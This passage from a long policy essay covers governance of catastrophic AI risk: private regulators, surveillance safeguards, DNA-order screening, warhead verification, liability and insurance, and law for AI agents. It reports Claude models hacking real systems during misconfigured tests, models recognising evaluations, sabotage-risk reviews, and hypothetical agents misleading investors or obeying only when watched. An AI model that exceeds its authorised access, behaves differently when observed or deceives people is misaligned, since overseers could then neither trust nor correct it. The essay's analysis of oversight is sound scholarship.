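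Competition could also encourage regulators to be lenient. Those that depend on AI companies for income have a reason to offer easy tests, and a company could threaten to leave a strict regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued securities paid for the ratings. The American commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

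Hadfield replies that a regulator would lose its whole business if it lost its licence, and that this threat is believable when there are several regulators, because companies could move to another. She also points out that industries capture public regulators through campaign donations and offers of future jobs. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely in her system and may be less likely.

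Her reply is convincing only where the government can measure the outcome. It could judge a regulator of self-driving cars by the number of crashes, but catastrophes are too rare for that. A lax regulator that let the yearly risk rise from 0.1% to 1% would still have a 90% chance of a decade without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for a careful one. Officials would have to judge the quality of the tests instead, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Regulatory markets therefore look promising for frequent, visible harms and much less so for catastrophic ones, especially when a regulator might have only one or two large customers.

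### Building capacity before deciding on restrictions

Private regulation thus still depends on a competent government. Winter and Bullock want governments to build that competence now and put off most restrictions until the need for them is clearer. They call this "radical optionality". Their argument has four premises:

- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
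- Nobody knows what its capabilities, benefits and dangers will be.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions to provide it.

Winter and Bullock recommend gathering information from developers, protecting employees who report dangers, testing models, hiring experts and helping companies guard their models against theft. These measures would place little burden on companies. They estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. They also oppose broad federal bans on state AI laws unless a federal law replaces those laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban of this kind.

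The proposal is radical because of its budget. Winter and Bullock would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition would justify this. That goes too far, since the same reasoning would support the same spending on any rival plan with a 5% chance of helping, and governments would still have to compare the plans. There is a far stronger case for governments to spend much more than they do now. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much as the United States gives its equivalent.

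Critics might say that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning that governments can misuse such powers.

A more serious difficulty is deciding when to stop waiting. Bullock (2026) admits that people may not agree on when models have become dangerous enough to regulate. Better information makes a technology's effects easier to foresee, which helps with half of Collingridge's dilemma, but it does not keep the technology easy to change. While officials learn, businesses come to depend on AI, and the companies that build it get richer and better at lobbying. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might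 require extra safeguards once tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Agreeing on such triggers in advance would make their strategy much stronger, because lawmakers would not have to begin the debate during an emergency.

### Learning through the courts

Dickinson offers "a defense of doing less". He would rely mainly on general laws against fraud, negligence and other wrongs, and let judges adapt them case by case. He thinks people usually respond to a new technology with wonder, then fear, and then bad legislation that favours established companies. For example, when Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state.

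Courts can often apply old law to new technology. OpenAI's ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been in prison for bribery. Decades earlier, in 1983, a Georgia court had applied libel law to a telephone directory that printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Liability depends on whether someone was at fault in publishing a false statement, even if no person wrote it. An AI company could therefore be liable if it designed its system carelessly, or if it learned of a false statement and did not correct it.

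Courts also have ways to deal with machines that nobody fully understands. If a kind of accident normally happens only through carelessness, a judge can presume negligence and leave the defendant to disprove it. In 2013 a federal judge let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed, even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software fault. Judges could go further and make companies liable for physical injuries without proof of fault.

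This approach lets judges see what went wrong before they decide what the law requires. It falls short of Fuller's standards, however, because a company may learn the precise rule only when it loses a case about something it has already done. It also works best when harms are common, victims can identify who caused them and the defendant can pay. An engineered pandemic would meet none of these conditions, and no company could compensate millions of victims. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large losses, but no insurer could cover a pandemic. Courts can develop the law on defamation and car crashes well, but the few harms that a society could not recover from need rules in advance, even if some of those rules turn out to be clumsy.

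## Checking compliance without creating an unchecked watcher

Rules can prevent a catastrophe only if somebody notices a breach in time. In June 1994 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. By the end of the year the police had found traces of sarin by-products in soil near the cult's compound. They were preparing to raid the compound in March 1995 when the cult attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

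Closer surveillance might have prevented the second attack. But the Japanese police had reason to be wary of investigating a religious group, because a special police force had persecuted believers and dissidents before 1945. A government that watches for dangerous acts can also use what it learns to blackmail opponents or break up protests. The people who check compliance therefore need enough power to catch a group like Aum Shinrikyo, but also limits on whom they can use it against.

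### Preventive policing

Bostrom considers the most extreme form of this problem, in which almost anyone could destroy a city. Punishing people afterwards would be useless. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom writes that states would instead have to "intercept anybody who begins preparing an act of mass destruction".

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that record all the time. Software interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can send the police. How well this would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from innocent work.

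A government with such a system could also arrest its opponents before they had organised. Bostrom accepts this and adds that even building the system and leaving it switched off would be risky, because a later government could switch it on. Suppose that constant surveillance halved a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe but added a 0.1% yearly risk of permanent tyranny. Over a century, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 9.5% to 4.9%, but surveillance would have added a 9.5% risk of tyranny. These figures are invented, but they show why it isn't enough for surveillance to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

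It would also miss some of the worst dangers. The Soviet germ weapons programme belonged to the state, and a police force answering to that state would have protected it.

### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's system, but he asks whether anyone could design surveillance that increases liberty. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people at least as much freedom as they have today. By "provably" he means mathematical proofs where possible and very strong practical safeguards everywhere else, since he doesn't think anyone could prove this guarantee mathematically for a real-world system.

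He is hopeful partly because most surveillance has been so badly designed. Outsiders rarely oversee it, and the agencies that run it seldom share the work with organisations that have different motives, so some improvements should be easy. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens.

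The comparison between the Stasi and Apple is weaker than it looks because the Stasi served a dictatorship, while Apple has to deal with courts, competitors and customers who can leave. The difference may therefore be an effect of the rule of law. Also, nobody outside a secret agency can count its abuses. Nielsen doesn't give a design, but several older ideas suggest what one might contain.

One check on a watcher is the warrant. Lord Halifax's warrant let his agents seize John Entick's papers indiscriminately. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, allows a warrant only if there is probable cause, and the warrant must describe the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized. Warrants work less well as a check when the judge hears only one side. The secret American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents rejected 11 of about 34,000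 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders point out that judges often made the government change an application before they approved it. But Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, had no lawyer in court to point out errors when the government applied to watch him, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

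The writer David Brin would let citizens watch the authorities too. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, which he prefers, anyone can see them, and there are cameras inside the police station. The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that equal information does not give people equal power. If a police officer demands your identity card, seeing his in return is not much help, because only he can make an arrest. Brin's idea is still useful for restraining officials, but it suits laboratories badly, because letting the public see everything they do would spread the knowledge that makes some of their work dangerous.

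A third approach divides the power to watch, so that no single body can both collect information and read it.

### Checking DNA orders

DNA synthesis is probably the best place to try this. Biologists who need a long piece of DNA usually order it from a company. Some sequences come from dangerous pathogens, so many companies screen both the order and the customer. Several of the largest formed a consortium in 2009 to agree on common standards. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. The Trump administration ordered a rewrite of that policy in May 2025.

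Screening costs money and rarely benefits the company that does it, so it is a clear case of non-market safety. Screening also creates a privacy problem. An order can reveal which drug a company is developing, and a central office that read every order would know the whole industry's research plans. The list of dangerous sequences is also sensitive, because it could guide an attacker.

SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that Kevin Esvelt helped to start, offers a free system that hides both. In simplified form, it works like this:

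1. The company's computer turns each short stretch of the order into a number, *h*. It disguises the number by raising it to a random power *r*, which it keeps to itself, and sends out *h*ʳ.
2. Three separate organisations each hold one part of a secret key. If the parts are *a*, *b* and *c*, the organisations return *h*ʳᵃ, *h*ʳᵇ and *h*ʳᶜ. Multiplied together, these make *h*ʳᵏ, where *k* = *a* + *b* + *c*.
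3. The company's computer removes its own disguise, which leaves *h*ᵏ, an encrypted version of the stretch.
4. A database holds the dangerous sequences, encrypted with the same key. If *h*ᵏ is among them, the order contains something on the list.

The system uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, like the hours on a clock, which makes it impractical to work backwards from the result. The key-holders never see the order, and the database receives only encrypted stretches of it. If there is a match, someone at the company asks the customer about it, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a virus. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the company can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

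A later search could use the same method. Suppose a new disease appeared, with a stretch of DNA that had not been on the list. If companies had kept their encrypted records, investigators could ask a judge for a warrant that named this stretch. Each key-holder would read the warrant before applying its part of the key. The search would reveal only the orders that matched, whereas Halifax's agents could read everything they found in Entick's house. A public log would show that a search had taken place, and the details could follow after the investigation.

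The key-holders' independence depends on how they are chosen, which mathematics cannot settle. If one government appointed all three, they could approve any search it wanted. It would be safer to choose a court, a privacy regulator and a body in another country. The secrecy of the list is also a weakness, because whoever controls it could add a harmless gene to find out who was working on that gene. To prevent this, several people with different loyalties would have to approve each addition, and an outside auditor would need to see the list unencrypted.

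### False alarms

Even an honest checker will mostly flag innocent people, because dangerous acts are rare. Suppose companies receive a million orders, five of them dangerous, and screening catches all five.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Dangerous orders found | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 5 | 1 in 21 |

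Even if a test is right about 99% of harmless orders, 1,999 out of every 2,000 alarms would be false. Whether this matters depends on what each alarm leads to. If it leads to half an hour of questions, 10,000 alarms take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for two or three full-time employees. If each led to an arrest, the system would be monstrous. Bostrom's freedom tags would be much harder to run fairly. Even if they wrongly accused each of eight billion wearers only once in thirty years, they would make about 730,000 false accusations a day.

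AI companies already have this problem with their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for more cases. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

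People would have needed about 77 working years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each. AI can therefore make thorough inspection practical, but it can also make tyranny easier. The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, for a country of 16 million, and a government with good AI could watch its people with far fewer. The result itself also calls for caution, because a model that reviews the work of similar models may share their blind spots.

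### Nuclear inspections and hidden warheads

Nuclear inspectors avoid much of this trouble by watching material instead of people. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors compare a country's records with what they measure, put seals on containers, install cameras, and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. After Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors, the agency drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gives them wider access, including to undeclared sites. Most countries have accepted it.

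The agency has little power to abuse. It cannot arrest anyone, its inspectors look for a narrow range of things, and it reports to a board of many governments. But inspections can still become a cover for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a separate group of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports made Iraq's earlier complaints about spies look much more reasonable, and gave other governments a reason to distrust inspectors.

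The problem is harder in disarmament. If a country offers to dismantle a warhead, inspectors need to know that it is real, but looking inside would teach them how to build one. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed solving this with a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Inspectors first choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile, which gives them good reason to think it is genuine. They then compare it with the warhead presented for inspection by passing neutrons through each onto a set of detectors. The host country secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite of the pattern that a real warhead would produce. Suppose a real warhead adds 300 counts at one detector and 700 at another. The host loads them with 700 and 300, so both finish at 1,000, and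 the inspectors learn nothing about the design. A fake that added 500 to each would instead leave 1,200 and 800.

The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors have the host prepare two sets, then decide at random which set to use on which warhead. A set loaded for the fake would give the wrong result on the genuine warhead, so the host has at best a 50% chance of going undetected. After ten rounds the chance is below one in a thousand. Researchers showed in 2016 that the method could distinguish between arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, but no treaty has used it on warheads.

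### What outsiders can verify about AI

Outsiders can already learn a fair amount about the physical side of AI. Satellite photographs show large data centres under construction, and outsiders can estimate how many chips a centre could run from its cooling equipment and power supply. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could track most of those chips from the point of sale.

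Knowing what the chips are doing is much harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give a record of the whole training run to inspectors, who would repeat randomly chosen segments to see whether the fingerprints matched. If the developer had forged 5% of the segments, checking 60 would expose the forgery about 95% of the time. But this covers only chips that the inspectors know about, and it would require new security features and the cooperation of chip makers.

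Even a complete record of training would not show that a model is safe. The warhead test works because inspectors can compare a warhead with one they know is genuine, but nobody has a model they know is safe. Testing a model's behaviour helps, but capable models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the company mainly about how much the model's ability to recognise tests weakened the evidence.

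Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. She wants outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside experts could judge the investigators' work. Her argument seems right for questions about whether a model might escape human control, but it applies less to simple commitments, such as a limit on training compute, which inspectors could check without settling difficult science.

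### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters that it had not noticed earlier.

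Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reassurance may not last long, because the models keep becoming more capable.

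Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions at Anthropic's request. But METR had read the internal version of the risk report, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was also limited, because it was fairly light and relied on a single document that Anthropic had written.

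By then Anthropic had agreed to more scrutiny. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that six METR staff had received company equipment and office space. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in certain categories.

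The new arrangement soon produced findings less favorable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe most of the missing evidence in general terms, but readers could not judge for themselves whether that evidence supported the conclusions.

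Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate safety concern, since a public report on how to speed up AI research might speed up the race. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the details from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive influenced the redactions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR could not be a real check because it had too few staff and close social ties to the company, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had. METR acknowledges the social ties and shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Its published criticism makes it unlikely that these ties have silenced it. Outside scrutiny has also helped directly, since Anthropic discovered the fourth of its hacking incidents while gathering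 transcripts for METR.

The evaluators' lack of authority is a more serious problem. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove those officials if it dislikes their findings. A law could give evaluators a right of entry that the company cannot revoke. It could also let a second reviewer read the redacted evidence and publish an opinion on whether each redaction was justified. Similarly, an independent lawyer in Britain can read secret material and reports publicly on how counter-terrorism laws are working.

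## Judging disputes and enforcing the rules

An inspector who finds a breach can usually only report it. Someone else has to decide whether the company broke a rule and, if it did, make it stop or pay. Courts mostly do this after the harm. A careless driver who injures a pedestrian pays damages, and the prospect of paying makes other drivers more careful. This works badly for technologies that could cause a catastrophe. Damages cannot bring back the dead, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no court to award them. Even after a smaller disaster, the damages could be far more than the company owns.

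### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost, the harm multiplied by its probability, is $1 billion. But if the company is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $50 million.

This affects which precautions are worth buying for a company. A safeguard that cost $200 million and halved the risk would save society $500 million on average but save the company only $25 million, so a company that considered only its own finances would not buy it. Lawyers call a wrongdoer "judgment-proof" if it owns too little to pay for the harm it causes.

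Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies would be unable to pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Several start-ups probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it would depend on whether investors continued to support them. A $1 trillion liability would exceed the net assets of any of these companies.

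Trout was surprised to conclude that this is not the industry's main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. They are racing for a huge market, and they talk as if the winner will decide humanity's future. This is a guess about two men, but it is plausible, and it counts against every remedy that works only through money.

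### What each remedy needs to know

The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works best when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and that rules set in advance work best when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or might never be sued. All three conditions apply to advanced AI, so no single remedy fits it well. The table applies the main remedies to the same release.

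| Remedy | What the company faces | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $50 million of expected cost | Who caused the harm |
| Liability plus $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $70 million | The chance of harm, and how careful the company is |
| Liability capped at $13.5 billion, with state cover above | $13.5 million, shared with the rest of the industry | The same, up to the cap |
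| Tax on danger | $1 billion, if officials set it correctly | The chance and size of the harm, before release |
| Licence | No release until the model passes | Whether this model is safe enough |
| Personal duties on executives | Fines or prison for the people in charge | Who made the decision, and what the duty required |

Insurance makes a company pay for a risk every year instead of only after a disaster. If the insurer lowers the premium for better safeguards, the company has a reason to adopt them. In a study cited by Trout, Judson Boomhower found that requiring oil and gas drillers in Texas to carry insurance improved environmental outcomes. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to hide information.

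Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but there are none for AI catastrophes. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to test AI systems directly, because the technology changes faster than anyone can collect data on claims. They also suggest a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. Members would share the cost of a disaster, so each would have a reason to check the others. But members might also use the mutual to keep out new competitors, particularly if the law made membership compulsory.

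Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours mandatory insurance limited to catastrophic accidents. The mandate would probably have more effect through insurers refusing cover than through the premiums they charge. Even a company that ignored a high premium would have to stop if no insurer would cover its model. Insurers would then in effect be issuing licences, so a company they refused would need some way to challenge the decision.

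The US Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1957, when private companies hesitated to build nuclear power stations because nobody would insure them against a meltdown. It passed the Price-Anderson Act. Under the current scheme, according to Trout and his co-authors, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Victims do not have to prove that the operator was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a smaller European version under the Paris Convention, which requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

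These schemes are meant to pay victims some money quickly, but the sums are small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion. Japanese law had put no cap on the operator's liability, yet the operator survived only because the state supported it and took control. A cap therefore partly writes into law what would happen anyway, which is that the state covers losses the operator can't. But it weakens the incentive to be careful, as the table shows, unless the government charges for its cover or demands safeguards in return. An "AI incident" would also be harder to identify than a reactor meltdown.

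The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after near misses, to hold companies liable for risking harms too large to pay for. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and does $10 million of damage, and the court finds a 1-in-5,000 chance that the same failure would have caused a $1 trillion disaster. The court could add $200 million in damages, which the company can pay. The proposal's weakness is that the court has to estimate the odds of something that did not happen. Companies would also have more reason to conceal near misses, so the proposal needs the kind of outside inspection that few of them yet accept.

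To tax danger, officials would have to make the same estimate before anything has gone wrong. If they put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the tax falls from $1 billion to $100 million. Unlike an insurer, they would not lose their own money by guessing too low. Taxing something easy to measure, such as computing power, would discourage large models but would not reward a company for making one safer.

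Licensing works regardless of a company's assets and does not require anyone to price the risk. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. In countries that had allowed the drug, thousands of babies were born with severely malformed limbs. Kelsey could refuse because the law required the company to prove that its drug was safe. Since nobody can yet prove that an AI model is safe, an official licensing AI models would need the wide discretion that Dicey distrusted.

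Personal duties avoid some of this difficulty, because courts can punish a missed precaution without estimating the chance of disaster. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had the authority to fix the problem and had not done so. His fine was only $250, but his personal liability matters more than the amount. If chief executives had to certify that their companies had run every required test, they would risk personal punishment that bankruptcy could not shield them from. But the duty has to be definite, or executives will protect themselves with paperwork.

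For the few activities that could cause irreversible harm, licensing backed by personal duties looks the most promising, because licences and duties can both work before harm occurs and against a company that cannot pay. Insurance suits large but survivable accidents, and state cover is worth having mainly for the victims' sake.

### Rules that technology enforces

In December 2018, reports of a drone closed Gatwick airport, near London, for two days. Some people wanted stricter rules, while others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone there. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, calls the second approach "technological management". A rule sets out what people ought to do but leaves them able to disobey, whereas technological management limits what they can do. A car might warn a speeding driver, report them to the authorities or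 prevent them from going faster, but only the last is technological management in the full sense.

Designing technology to prevent people from breaking a rule is appealing where punishment would come too late. Many American nuclear weapons have coded locks that prevent a crew from arming them without authority from above. Few people would prefer to rely on the crew's respect for the law. In other settings the public has resisted. The US Department of Transportation once estimated that 7,000 lives a year would be saved if cars would not start until people fastened their seat belts. Congress rejected the idea in 1974, largely because its members regarded a car as a private space.

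The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt thinks that the rule of law is at risk. *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, a study from her COHUBICOL research project, connects the rule of law with printed text. A printed statute reaches distant readers, and its authors cannot control how they interpret it. Readers disagree about what it means, so they need an independent court to hear their arguments and decide. A driver whose car has a speed limiter has no chance to argue that his passenger is dying and the road is empty. According to the study, norms that people cannot contest in court are "discipline, management or administration" and not law.

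Hildebrandt leaves room for machines in enforcement, but she wants "legal protection by design", which means building in both the rule and a way to contest decisions made under it. If a DNA synthesiser refused an order, for example, the customer would get a reason and could appeal to a person with the power to release the order.

Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, caution against exaggerating how new enforcement by code is. They expect the balance between law and code to shift, but do not think code will replace law. Locks and speed bumps have long helped enforce the law. But each enforces one rule in one place, while AI might enforce thousands of rules everywhere.

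Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, discusses a proposal for "micro-directives", such as a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one experienced driver on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. Each person would know only their own instructions, so citizens could not easily compare their treatment or object to it together. Such law would not be general in Fuller's sense. Günther also fears that people who never have to apply a rule themselves would lose the ability to judge whether it is good. He accepts that it would be hard to object to a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car, and treats the problem as one of degree.

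Perfect enforcement would also make bad laws harder to remove. In 1955 police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested fifteen-year-old Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up her seat on a segregated bus. She and three other women later sued, and in 1956 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the segregation was unconstitutional. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that AI enforcement could end civil disobedience of this kind, and could punish people before a court has heard their challenge to a law. AI enforcement would give great power to whoever controls the AI agents. A company could have them ignore laws that hurt its business, and a government could use them against dissent without needing police officers, who might refuse.

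These warnings matter most for ordinary laws, which are often unjust or badly drafted. They matter much less for a rule against making a pandemic virus, since it is hard to imagine a just protest that requires one. It would therefore make sense to reserve hard technical limits for a short public list of acts that could cause irreversible harm, and to let courts review the list. Brownsword would require public debate before introducing such limits, and suggests that the community may also want a human override and a way to reverse the limits. An attacker could trick or bribe whoever holds the override, so for the worst acts two or three people should have to agree to use it.

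### Fair process in secret and technical cases

In March 1979 an American judge ordered *The Progressive*, a small magazine, not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked this out without access to secret documents. The judge reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might help to cause a nuclear war, while wrongly banning it would restrict free speech. The magazine's lawyers saw secret evidence that they could not discuss with their clients. In September, during an appeal, a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case.

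A dispute about a dangerous AI model could easily take the same form. Suppose a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model because secret tests suggest it can help someone make a pathogen. At a minimum, the company should get notice of the case against it and the main protections on Waldron's list (reasons, an independent judge and an appeal), and any emergency powers should expire. Secrecy and technical difficulty make all of these safeguards harder to provide.

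A company cannot answer an accusation it has not seen, but a full account of what the model revealed might itself show readers how to cause harm. Britain's highest court faced a similar conflict in 2009, in a case about terrorism suspects whose movements the government had restricted on secret evidence. It held that the government must tell a suspect enough about the allegations for him to instruct his lawyer effectively, even if it would rather lift the restrictions than disclose that much. A regulator could likewise tell the company which capability the tests had found and show the details only to a few employees with security clearance.

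A decision is hard to explain when the evidence is a score from a program. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, although the sentencing judge had seen a risk score from commercial software whose maker kept its method secret. The court said such scores must carry warnings and must not decide a sentence. Loomis could check the information that went into his score but not how the software weighed it. A regulator that used one AI system to judge another would need to make its evidence easier to check, for instance by giving the regulated company tests it could repeat.

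An independent judge may not understand the tests. Germany's Federal Patent Court deals with this by having scientists and engineers sit as judges alongside lawyers. The same arrangement could work for AI, but many people who know enough have worked for the companies or hope to. Those appointed as judges would have to disclose those interests, and neither a minister nor a company should be able to remove them for an unwelcome ruling.

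If an order takes effect only after an appeal, people can keep using the model in the meantime, and thieves may copy it. If it takes effect at once, a mistaken order could ruin the company before it wins its appeal. *The Progressive* had to wait about six months. It would be better for orders to take effect immediately but expire after a few days unless the regulator persuaded a judge to extend them. Compensation for mistaken orders would make officials more careful, but large sums could also make them too timid.

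Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. For more than forty years, presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each extension should need a larger majority in the legislature, rising to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. But only the power to act without a hearing should lapse this way. A lasting ban should go through the ordinary licensing process, where the company can contest it.

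## Governing AI systems that obey, use and make law

Courts and regulators act on people and companies, and rely on them to control their machines. Control is harder when companies give whole projects to AI agents. Kolt imagines a founder who has three agents build a start-up without supervision. One collects market data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors. The agents could breach the websites' terms, infringe a patent and mislead the investors before the founder knew.

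Kolt expects AI agents to have three legal roles. They are subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with the law or break it. They will also use law. The start-up's agents might buy data under a contract, then want to sue the supplier for failing to deliver it. Agents cannot sue today, but they can already use websites to hire people to act on their behalf. Finally, agents will make and enforce law. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and some American federal judges have used AI to help draft opinions.

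### Fear of punishment and acceptance of rules

The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin saw laws as a sovereign's commands, backed by the threat of harm. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, who cares only about the consequences for himself. On this view, governing AI agents means finding penalties they would act to avoid, such as switching them off, cancelling their registration or confiscating their assets.

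Kolt doubts that this would work. Developers may not want to build in penalties that lose them business, and people may be unable to switch off an agent more capable than they are. An agent's motives may also differ so much from a person's that threats have no effect. Even an agent that responds to threats will break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. If a breach earns the agent's owner $50,000 and carries a 1% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is only $10,000.

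The twentieth-century legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought theories like Austin's left out an important part of how law works. In a healthy legal system, people can take what he called the internal point of view, using the rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct. A driver who takes this view stops at a red light even on an empty road, and thinks another driver who doesn't stop is in the wrong, whether or not he thinks the traffic code is wise.

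An AI agent that behaved this way would obey the law even when nobody was watching. It might also respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. Kolt quotes Bruce Schneier's prediction that an AI system told to make "maximum profit legally" would find loopholes that people might never notice. But an agent that accepts a rule can look exactly like one that obeys only because it expects to be caught, so developers will struggle to know which they have trained.

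### Training agents to follow the law

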